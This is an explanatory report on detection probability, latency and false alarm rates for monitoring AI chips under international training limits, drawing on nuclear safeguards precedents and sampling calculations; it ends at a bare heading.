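# Detection probability, latency and false alarm rates as metrics for AI compute monitoring

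## What the three measures mean for limits on AI training

Compute monitoring means checking where specialised AI chips are and what they are used for, so that a state or an international body can tell whether others are keeping to agreed limits on AI development. Researchers have proposed it mainly to support agreements that would halt the training of the most capable models or cap its scale. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification as any process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. How well a monitoring system does this depends on the probability that it detects a violation, how long detection takes, and how often it flags someone who has done nothing wrong.

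### Training runs and the chips they need

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Software feeds a neural network very large amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the network's internal numbers, to improve its output. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, distinguishes two stages. Pretraining produces a raw model that is good at compressing, and therefore predicting, text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to write code, solve science problems and behave as an assistant. Running the finished model to answer requests is a separate activity called inference.

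The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. An H100, an Nvidia chip, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ of these per second in a number format common in training, and a real run might achieve 40% of that. At this speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one H100 about 8,000 years, or 100,000 H100s about a month, which is why large runs need so many chips. Because stocks contain many types of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100.

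The chips also have to work in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle, repeated about once a second, in which the chips compute and then exchange their results. No step can finish until the slowest chip is done. Power consumption rises and falls with this cycle, so a meter outside the machines could detect the pattern.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, gave broader reasons for watching chips instead of data or algorithms. Chips are physical, so nobody can copy them, and governments can count and withhold them. Production is also concentrated, and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips.

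FLOP is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. A monitor could therefore catch every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and still miss the models that worried the states that agreed to the limit. Detection probability measures how well monitoring enforces a limit, not whether the limit is set in the right place.

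What monitors have to verify depends on the stage an agreement has reached. During a complete pause, any large training run is a violation, but monitors still have to tell training from inference. Data centres would presumably go on running existing models, and the *Summary* of the verification problem from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt, points out that most chips that run AI can also train it.

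Monitoring is harder once states allow some training again, so a system that performed well during a pause might then do noticeably worse. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps runs above an upper limit illegal, requires approval and monitoring for runs in a middle band, and requires neither for the smallest. Under these rules, detecting training doesn't prove a violation, and monitors also have to establish how large a run is and whether it is the approved one. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that the power meter in their own method would pick up the rhythm of permitted training too, and that monitors would need further measurements to work out which run a signal belongs to and how big that run is.

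### Three places where a violation can occur

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that if anyone holds enough chips to break an agreement, those chips must be under a control regime. The regime can then fail in three ways.

An operator can misuse chips that monitors already know about. At a declared data centre, which its operator has reported to the monitoring body and opened to checks, the operator might label training as inference or let a small approved run grow past its limit. The proposed checks include resident inspectors, cameras, power meters and replay, in which a verifier re-runs a sample of the recorded computations to check that they match the declaration. Scher and Thiergart add what they call compute accounting, in which the site keeps a register of what its chips did, monitors test the register, and the operator then shows that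 too few chip-hours are left over for a prohibited run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose similar logs for AI companies. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat basic logging, but argue that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

New chips can also fail to enter monitoring, for instance if a smuggler diverts them between the factory and the data centre. To detect this, monitors would track each chip from fabrication to installation. The narrow supply chain makes tracking easier, because ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

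Finally, chips that left the factory before the agreement began may be at undeclared sites. A hidden project is AI development on chips or at sites concealed from the monitoring body. Finding one requires searching for undeclared chips or sites rather than inspecting declared ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden buildings to fail first. If the other two routes fail, inspectors can cut the power to a known building and governments can stop production at a handful of factories, though these are crude last resorts. Neither measure works on a building nobody has found. The search gets easier if governments can track new chips, because the hidden stock of chips can then no longer grow.

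Their confidence about known chips depends on the measures working as designed, and they leave aside how the United States and China would check each other. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the same monitoring methods in more detail and judged that states could probably circumvent the technical ones until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how effective they would be.

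A state that intends to cheat will choose among these routes, so an average detection probability across all of them is of little use. If monitors would catch 99% of violations at declared sites but only 20% of hidden projects, the state would choose a hidden project and face a 20% chance of detection.

### Detection probability, latency and false alarms

Detection probability is the chance that monitoring detects a violation of a stated size within a stated time, given that the violation occurs. Detection latency is the time from the start of a violation to its detection. The false alarm rate is the share of compliant sites, workloads or periods that monitoring wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of monitored cases that are violations. It describes the cases rather than the monitoring system, and it is usually unknown.

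An invented example shows how these fit together. Monitors watch 1,000 sites for a month, and 10 of the sites are breaking the rules.

| | Monitors flag the site | Monitors do not flag the site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site in violation | 9 (detected violations) | 1 (missed violation) | 10 |
| Compliant site | 50 (false alarms) | 940 (correctly left alone) | 990 |

The detection probability, from the first row, is 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false alarm rate, from the second, is 50 out of 990, or about 5%. The base rate is 10 out of 1,000. The chance that a flagged site is guilty is 9 out of 59, or 15%. This is easily confused with the detection probability but is much lower, so an alarm should start an inquiry rather than settle it. A false accusation, meaning a formal or public charge of violation against a party that complied, comes later than an alarm and is rarer.

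The table shows only the totals at the end of the month, so it does not include latency. The nine detections might have come on the first day or the thirtieth. The timing matters because it determines the response window, which is the time other states have to act between detection and the completion of the violation. Detection after a training run has finished may still justify a penalty, but the model will already exist.

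*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports all three measures for one physical chip. Kimpson clamped a current probe to an Nvidia H200, recorded the chip's current during permitted work, and trained a detector to flag anything that looked different. Kimpson then interleaved short bouts of prohibited training with inference. The detector caught all 188 bouts, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

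This is an excellent result for one chip running a small model, but if each of 100,000 chips had its own detector and produced false alarms at the same rate, monitors would receive about 11,000 an hour. A false alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it applies to each chip, site, five-minute reading or whole run.

### What "90% detection" leaves out

A claim that a system detects 90% of violations has no definite meaning unless it includes the size of the violation, the time allowed for detection and what the violator does to hide it.

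The probability of detecting a site depends partly on its size. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws roughly 100 megawatts and needs an industrial cooling plant. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it difficult to conceal, though not impossible. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and has cooling equipment like that on ordinary commercial buildings. It uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized business, of which there are millions. The same satellites and analysts might find nearly all of the large sites and almost none of the small ones.

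Whether the container matters depends on where the limit is set. By the arithmetic above, 100 chips would need about 80 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but less than ten months to reach 10²⁴, and published proposals set their outright bans at thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Many containers could also share one training run. Scher and Thiergart warn that such distributed training may require monitors to watch even fairly small data centres. A low detection probability for a single small site is tolerable only if a violator cannot combine many such sites to carry out a prohibited run.

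Concealment can increase the time needed to detect a training run. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply and searched its readings for the rhythm of training. When the operator made no effort to hide, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%. When the operator used the most effective disguise they found, a test that accumulated evidence over many readings detected 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

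All of these numbers describe the same meter, so an advocate could accurately quote 96% and a sceptic 44%. Longer monitoring does not always close the gap, because 25 of the 200 disguised runs produced so little evidence that this test would never have flagged them. However, in a small-scale experiment the disguise raised the computation needed to reach the same result by 93%, which makes a violation longer or larger and gives monitors using other methods more to find. The traces were synthetic, and the inference part of the model in particular has not been compared with measured data, so the percentages illustrate the problem better than they predict how a real meter would perform.

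### Where to set the alarm

Most monitoring methods produce a score for how suspicious a reading looks, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score raises an alarm. Prohibited work tends to score higher than permitted work, but the two ranges can overlap because some permitted workloads look odd and some disguised training looks ordinary. Lowering the threshold therefore increases both detections and false alarms, and raising it reduces both.

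In one variant of Kimpson's experiment, the detector learned from recordings of only one kind of permitted work, generating text for users. With a threshold set on the same kind of work, it caught hidden training but also flagged idle chips as suspicious 99.97% of the time. When Kimpson changed only the threshold, resetting it with recordings that included idle periods, the alarms on idle chips stopped, but the detector missed all 188 bouts of hidden training.

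A monitor in that condition looks the same to its owner as a working monitor at a compliant site, because neither raises an alarm. One way to tell them apart is to feed the monitor readings from known training from time to time and check whether it flags them. The blinded detector flagged 0.17% of such readings, while the working one had flagged all of them.

The trade-off between detection and false alarms is more severe in some cases than in others. When Kimpson's detector had learned from every kind of permitted work, the scores lay so far apart that the choice of threshold hardly mattered. With the threshold set so that anywhere from 1% to 10% of the reference readings exceeded it, the detector caught all 188 bouts and raised at most four false alarms on idle periods. Better sensors and fuller records of permitted work can improve both rates at once, which moving the threshold cannot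 do.

Waiting for more readings can improve them too, but it increases latency. A day contains 288 five-minute readings. If a monitor raised an alarm at every reading above a threshold that 1% of readings from compliant sites exceed, and if the readings were independent, a compliant site would have about a 94% chance of at least one false alarm each day. Kimpson and colleagues avoided this by accumulating evidence over many readings before flagging a run. Their test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of compliant operation, but the most effective disguise let its user train undetected for hours.

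## How nuclear safeguards and test-ban talks set standards for detection

Nuclear inspectors have had to quantify detection since the 1970s, and their experience is the closest precedent for monitoring AI chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. These inspections, and the accounts that plant operators keep for them, are known as safeguards. The model agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty states the objective of safeguards as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but does not quantify "timely" or "significant".

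### Turning "timely detection" into four numbers

The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside experts set up in 1975, supplied the figures for IAEA safeguards. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts that the group identified four terms that needed numerical values and sent its estimates to the IAEA in 1977. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material with which a government might be able to make one nuclear explosive. Detection time is the maximum time allowed between a diversion and its detection, so it limits detection latency. The other two were detection probability, which the group put at 90 to 95%, and false alarm probability, which it put below 5%.

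The significant quantity and the detection time depend on the material. In its *Safeguards Glossary* of 2001, the IAEA listed these values:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to turn it into bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
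| Spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of the plutonium in it | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In a booklet from the early 1980s, the IAEA explained that the 8 kg and 25 kg figures match estimates of how much material one device takes, including unavoidable losses in manufacture. It traced those estimates to a 1967 United Nations report. The detection times are based on the conversion times in the third column, which assume that the state has already built and tested every other part of the bomb. On the group's advice, the agency provisionally set each detection time within a factor of about three of the conversion time. Spent fuel has a longer detection time than separated plutonium because a state must first extract the plutonium chemically at a reprocessing plant.

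The agency wanted a detection probability high enough to deter governments and reassure their neighbours, but it did not derive the 90 to 95% figure in a comparable way. It admitted that it could not know how a government would perceive the risk or what penalties other states would impose. The 5% false alarm rate limits how many discrepancies inspectors have to investigate. The agency used this rate only to decide how many samples to take. It expected false conclusions to be far rarer than 5%, because inspectors would look for an innocent explanation before accusing anyone.

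The advisory group called the four numbers provisional guidelines, and none was binding. The agency set a separate inspection goal for each plant based on what its instruments could achieve there. At a few plants handling low-enriched uranium, this goal was as loose as five significant quantities.

Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, which campaigned for stricter figures, accepted the shortest conversion time. He estimated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he thought the quantities were about eight times too large, since a technically advanced state could build a small weapon with 1 kg of plutonium. He was also puzzled by the one-month goal, because a state could finish the metal parts in ten days, almost three weeks before the detection deadline. Even with immediate detection, the agency's staff would hardly have time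 to write their report, let alone apply diplomatic pressure.

### How material accounting works

Inspectors can count nuclear material that comes as separate objects. At a typical research reactor, they aim to notice a single missing fuel assembly, which normally holds no more than 400 grams of highly enriched uranium. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel and moves the plutonium through pipes and tanks, so inspectors there have to measure it.

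The operator takes an inventory at the start of a period, records everything that enters and leaves, and takes another inventory at the end. The material balance is then:

balance = starting inventory + transfers in − transfers out − final inventory

With perfect measurements and no losses, the balance would be zero. A positive balance is called "material unaccounted for", and it can come from theft, powder stuck inside the equipment or measurement error. Statisticians therefore estimate the standard deviation of the balance, the typical size of the discrepancy that measurement error alone would produce. According to *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, the usual rule is to raise an alarm when the balance exceeds two to three standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, a plant that has lost nothing will cross the lower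 threshold in about 2.3% of periods and the higher one in about 0.1%.

Taking more measurements reduces random error, which averages out, but does much less to reduce systematic error. A badly calibrated instrument shifts every reading in the same direction until someone recalibrates it, so the resulting error grows with the amount of material the plant handles.

Another problem is that the operator takes the measurements, and a government that wanted to cheat could order it to falsify them. Inspectors deal with this by remeasuring a sample of the items and comparing their results with the operator's.

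### A plant where the error exceeds a bomb's worth

Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to process 800 tons of spent fuel a year and recover up to 8 tons of plutonium, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated what accounting could detect at a plant of this size. Lyman (2005) revisited the calculation in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* Miller assumed one inventory a year and a measurement error of 1%, then the international norm for such plants. His result implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium, 1% of which is 75 kg, or more than nine significant quantities.

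Holding false alarms to 5% requires an alarm threshold 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or about 123 kg. A diversion of exactly 123 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of a loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the diversion has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, which brings it to 246 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs.

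The same assumptions give the chance of an alarm for smaller amounts:

| Plutonium diverted over the year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 96 kg (8 kg every month) | 12 | 36% |
| 123 kg | 15 | 50% |
| 246 kg | 31 | 95% |

With material accounting alone, and no cameras or seals, taking enough plutonium for one bomb raises the chance of an alarm by only about one percentage point.

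More frequent balances would make a sudden theft easier to detect. In a week the plant would process about 144 kg of plutonium, and 1% of that is only 1.4 kg, so a loss of 8 kg would stand out. Miller also concluded that weekly inventories could reveal an abrupt diversion of one significant quantity. But a full inventory of a large plant itself takes about a week, because the operator has to clean out the equipment first (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014, *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*). The IAEA's booklet put the practical maximum at four shutdowns a year.

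Near-real-time accountancy instead uses instruments to estimate the contents of a running plant, but its value depends on their accuracy. Kuperman and colleagues saw no progress in reducing the basic measurement error, which the IAEA still put at 1% in 2001.

### Whether inspectors meet the goals

A leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, provided an unplanned test of latency. According to Lyman, a pipe leaked solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, about 24 significant quantities. The plant's safeguards staff first noticed a discrepancy in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, and it took another month to establish the cause. Euratom, the European inspectorate responsible for the plant, had the same one-month detection goal as the IAEA. The plutonium never left the building and nobody was trying to hide the loss, so a deliberate diversion could have taken longer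 to find.

An alarm may not be resolved quickly either. At a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, about 69 kg of material was unaccounted for by 1994. Much of it was probably powder stuck to the equipment, but the IAEA could not rule out with 95% confidence that at least one significant quantity was missing. The operator initially refused to cut the equipment open. After the dispute became public, the operator spent more than two years and $100 million reducing the figure to below 10 kg.

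Sources disagree on how often the agency meets its timeliness goals. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, concluded that it rarely did and lacked the resources for many more inspections. However, Heinonen (2017), in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting*, cited the agency's report for 2000, in which it fully met the goals at 85% of facilities with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, including spent fuel. Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, complained that the report for 2015 no longer included such results.

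These figures contradict "rarely", at least for 2000. But the agency counted a goal as met if inspectors had carried out the required checks on schedule and resolved anomalies within set limits, so the figures do not measure the probability that those checks would have exposed a diversion. Roberts himself thought that the agency had formally met its timeliness goals in Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya while all four were pursuing illegal nuclear activities.

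The IAEA had already answered some of the criticism in its booklet. It argued that a target beyond the reach of existing instruments would be unreasonable, and that a looser goal would reduce the chance of detecting a smaller diversion but not eliminate it. It said cameras and seals would make up for some of the weakness in accounting, though it could not satisfactorily calculate how much. Anyone who diverted low-enriched uranium would also have to process it further, which would give inspectors another chance to detect the diversion. The agency doubted that a government would suddenly seize a large amount, because the next inventory would reveal it and the government could instead legally leave the treaty at three months' notice. It nevertheless called the situation "obviously not entirely satisfactory". The advisory group reached a similar view in 2004, when it found the agency's criteria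 "basically sound".

Achievable targets are useful for planning inspections, but they reflect what the instruments can do, which may fall far short of what security requires. At Miller's plant, the remaining chance of detecting the loss of one bomb's worth of material through accounting was almost indistinguishable from the false alarm rate. Cameras and seals can improve the chance of detection, but Kuperman and colleagues note that the tangle of pipes, valves and tanks prevents their use in many parts of a reprocessing plant.

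### Iraq and the problem of undeclared sites

The four numbers apply to sites that governments have declared. Iraq accepted inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors learned that it had secretly enriched uranium and experimented with reprocessing. Roberts notes that some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspection agreements did not cover. Better accounting in the inspected buildings would not have revealed the secret work. Before this discovery, the agency had seen its task as verifying declared material and facilities.

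The agency responded in 1993 with Programme 93+2, a set of reforms intended to check that a government's declarations were complete as well as correct. According to the 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary, the reforms that needed new legal powers became the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it give inspectors more information and wider access. Progress was limited, however, and in 2011 Herman Nackaerts, then head of safeguards, said that the system "was manifestly failing" to detect activities such as those in Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran.

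Methods for calculating the detection probability at declared nuclear sites are well developed, but nobody has found a reliable way to calculate it at undeclared ones. In *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021), researchers from the IAEA and US laboratories simulated inspections to estimate the probability of detecting any diversion between zero and two significant quantities. In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues called estimating this probability for undeclared facilities "an unsolved task". A hidden plant could be anywhere in a country, and it is not clear beforehand which clue would reveal it.

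The crudest of the suggested starting points is to borrow the detection probability from declared sites. If a full set of inspections there has a 90% chance of detection, analysts assume 90% for a full set of searches elsewhere and 45% for half of them. This is simple, but there is hardly any way to check the assumption.

Analysts could instead list the clues that a hidden plant would produce and estimate how likely each clue is with and without a plant. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that a plant exists. But the calculation needs a starting probability for each country, and using the same one for every country would be fair but unrealistic.

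Counting past cases avoids this problem. Of Roberts's four countries, the IAEA detected the violation only in North Korea, with help from American satellite images. That would make the detection probability 25%, but four cases are too few to support such an estimate. The count also omits any programme that nobody has discovered, so the true figure could be lower.

The remaining proposal is to break intelligence work into five stages, from planning the search to reporting the result, and estimate the chance of an error at each. Experts would still have to supply these estimates. If every stage had a 10% chance of missing the plant, and the errors were independent, the overall detection probability would be 59%.

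The IAEA seems to have chosen a more modest approach. According to *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* (Arno, 2022), IAEA presentations suggested that targets for undeclared activities would specify how often analysts do particular reviews and, where possible, how often inspectors visit. Outsiders can check whether the agency has met such targets, but the targets don't show how likely it is to find a hidden plant.

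### Test-ban inspections and effective verification

When the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear tests, seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The two governments therefore discussed a yearly quota of on-site inspections to settle doubtful cases. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three and the United States wanted seven, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

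If, hypothetically, the instruments left 70 unexplained events a year, seven inspections would cover a tenth of them and three would cover about 4%. Most events would go unexamined under either quota, though inspectors could pick the most suspicious ones, and a country testing secretly could not be sure of escaping detection. Daley argues that neither quota came from a seismological calculation. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and inspections also gave the other side opportunities to spy. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

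Later American arms-control policy used a standard called effective verification, which requires monitoring to detect a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. It does not require monitoring to catch every violation. The required detection probability and latency therefore depend on what a violation would achieve. The IAEA's booklet made a related point about its own quantities, noting that the loss of 8 kg of plutonium might have serious consequences in a country without nuclear weapons but almost none in a country that already had an arsenal.

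This standard is better than a fixed number of inspections because it ties detection to the response window. Governments can still disagree about which violations are significant and which methods of evasion are plausible. Daley gives the example of cavity decoupling, in which a state explodes a bomb inside a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. The effect was real, but opponents of a test ban assumed that a cheat could achieve it easily, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught. He expects the same dispute over the size of undeclared training run that monitors must be able to detect, and how quickly they must detect it.

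### What carries over to chips

All four safeguards numbers have a natural counterpart in chip monitoring, and chips avoid the worst problem of material accounting, which is measurement error. At Rokkasho, a 1% error amounts to nine bombs' worth of plutonium. Chips are separate objects, like fuel assemblies, so inspectors can count them exactly. If a data centre's register lists 100,000 chips and inspectors find 99,000, measurement error cannot explain the difference, so either 1,000 chips are missing or the records are wrong.

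Operators can cheat even when the count is correct. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another site for the duration of an inspection and replacing missing items with dummies. Operators could try both with chips, so inspectors would need to check each chip's identity and compare several sites at the same time.

A chip count also doesn't show what the chips are doing. For that problem, the closer comparison is an enrichment plant, where an operator can make weapons-grade uranium on the same machines that make reactor fuel. Miller, whom Cochran quotes, thought that inspectors had become much better at detecting this since 1995, when they began to swab surfaces for tiny particles of highly enriched uranium. Training an AI model leaves no such particles, so monitors depend on logs and power readings.

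Splitting a violation among many sites is probably a more serious threat with chips than with nuclear material. The IAEA considered whether a government might take less than one significant quantity from each of many plants. It judged this unattractive because the plan would involve different materials and require many operators to cooperate. Chips at separate sites can work on one training run, and one company or government might control all of them.

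Hidden compute sites may be easier or harder to find than hidden nuclear sites, depending on the size of the prohibited run. Miller estimated that a centrifuge plant making about 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year would need less than 100 kilowatts and around 500 square metres. A container with 100 H100-equivalents draws roughly as much power, so Iraq's example applies most directly to compute limits so low that a site this small could break them.

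Inspections of data centres would also raise the worry about spying that troubled the test-ban talks. In 2004 Brazil hid much of its Resende enrichment plant from IAEA inspectors behind walls and coverings to protect commercial secrets, and admitted them only after further negotiation. Daley points out that records detailed enough to verify a training run could reveal how a laboratory works or how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. Restricting access to protect these secrets would leave more doubt about compliance.

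The significant quantity does not transfer well to AI compute. The IAEA still listed 8 kg for plutonium in 2022, and even Cochran objected that the figure had always been too high, not that it had become outdated. By contrast, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling, so a threshold in chips or FLOP would need regular revision.

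## Calculating how many checks are needed to catch a violation

Nuclear inspectors remeasure only some of the items in a plant. Monitors of AI chips would also have to work from samples, because re-running every computation in a large data centre would take a second data centre. But if 1% of a site's records are false, about 300 random checks will probably expose at least one, whether the site produces 100,000 records or a billion.

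### The sampling formula

Suppose that a share f of the items on a list is illicit. The items could be chips, training steps or replies to users. A monitor picks one at random, and the chance that it is illicit is f. If it is, the check recognises the violation with probability d. One check therefore exposes the violation with probability fd and misses it with probability 1 − fd. If the monitor makes n checks and each is independent of the others, they all miss with probability (1 − fd)ⁿ. The detection probability is:

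P = 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

Solving for n gives the number of checks needed for a chosen detection probability:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − fd)

| Illicit share (f) | Chance that a check recognises it (d) | Checks for 90% detection | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 1 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 460 | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For small violations, 95% detection takes about 3/(fd) checks. Halving either the illicit share or the quality of the check doubles the work.

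The formula treats each pick as a fresh draw from the whole list, so the length of the list does not appear in it. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for auditing companies that train models for clients, uses the exact calculation, in which no item is picked twice. The two results differ little unless the sample is a large part of the list. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes an operator who tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation while the client checks ten. The formula gives a detection probability of 65.1%, and the exact calculation gives 65.3%. On a list of 1,000 items with 10 illicit ones, avoiding repeats lowers the number of checks needed for 95% detection from 299 to 258.

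But a limit on AI training is set as an amount of computation rather than a share of the fleet's work. At 40% of their peak speed, 200,000 H100s perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. If 2,995 checks of their work find nothing illicit, monitors can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of it was illicit. That 0.1% could still amount to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than the strictest published proposals would allow in a single run. If the fleet doubles and the limit stays the same, monitors have to make about twice as many checks.

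### Shavit's scheme for inspecting chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applied this reasoning to AI chips. In its scheme, a chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) interrupts the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The operator keeps the copy, and the firmware records only a hash, which is a short code calculated from the copy. If anyone altered the copy, recalculating the hash would almost certainly give a different code.

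The operator also keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors pick chips at random from an international directory of owners. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. The operator must then produce a transcript that leads to the weights behind each hash, and inspectors re-run parts of it on a computer that both sides trust. Inspectors need to find only one chip with evidence of the prohibited run.

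In terms of the formula, f is the share of the owner's chips that took part in the run, and d is the chance that a chip holds a snapshot from it. Shavit assumed one snapshot every ten days on average and an inspection period of 30 days, which makes d about 95%. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, spread over a year, would occupy about 4,000 H100s at full speed. If the owner has 100,000 chips, f is 4%, and 90% detection takes about 60 inspections a year. Smaller runs need far more:

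| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s occupied for a year | Inspections a year, owner with 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, stock of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (PaLM) | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

To catch a run the size of GPT-3, inspectors would have to examine the equivalent of a quarter of the owner's chips every year. The last column matters if several companies, perhaps on their government's orders, each contribute a few chips to a shared run, because inspectors then have to treat all the companies' chips as one stock.

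Shavit estimated how many inspectors such a system would need, assuming 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP with 90% probability would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector carried out 1,000 a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

An operator gains little by spreading a run over fewer chips for longer. Each chip inspectors pick is less likely to belong to the run, but the run lasts through more rounds of inspection. Shavit found that making a run 100 times as long reduced the detection probability by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely.

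The guarantee does not cover runs that end just above the limit. A snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit does not prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped the run at that point. The figures in the table therefore apply only to runs that reach at least twice the stated size. To catch runs of a given size, inspectors can plan for half that size, which requires about twice as many inspections.

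### Replaying records instead of inspecting chips

The scheme's main weakness is that it relies on each chip to log its own activity. An operator has unlimited physical access to its chips, and Shavit accepted that a skilled attacker could defeat the chips' security features, though a later inspection might reveal the damage. Many chips already in use lacked the necessary features. Baker and colleagues estimated that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

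Later designs collect evidence outside the chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes network taps, which copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers. The taps send the verifier only hashes of the traffic, and the operator stores the traffic itself. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data inside a sealed room at the data centre. There, at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, re-run the work and compare results. An operator who cannot produce data that match a hash fails the check outright.

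This means monitors sample individual pieces of work instead of chips. They can also fit the equipment to existing data centres, but they have to guard the site continuously, because a cable that bypasses the taps would defeat the system.

Replay needs only a small share of the data centre's computing power. Suppose the replay computers have 1% of that power and need ten times the original computation to repeat a piece of work, because they run code written for different chips. They can then check one record in 1,000. An operator who falsifies 1,000 records has a 63% chance of being caught, and one who falsifies 2,995 has a 95% chance.

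How much 2,995 false records matter depends on how much computation each one covers. The total is negligible if each record covers one reply to a user, but about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if each covers an hour's work by 1,000 H100s. Smaller records therefore give monitors a tighter limit on this total for the same replay budget.

Replay also has to give the same answer as the original computation. AI chips round numbers as they add them, and the result depends on the order of addition, so an honest re-run can produce slightly different output. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that a cheat could plausibly blame a mismatch on this noise. A monitor who accepts approximate matches may miss small changes, which lowers d. Cankaya proposes recording the details that determine the rounding, such as the software version and the number of requests the chip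 handled together, so that a re-run can match the original exactly.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

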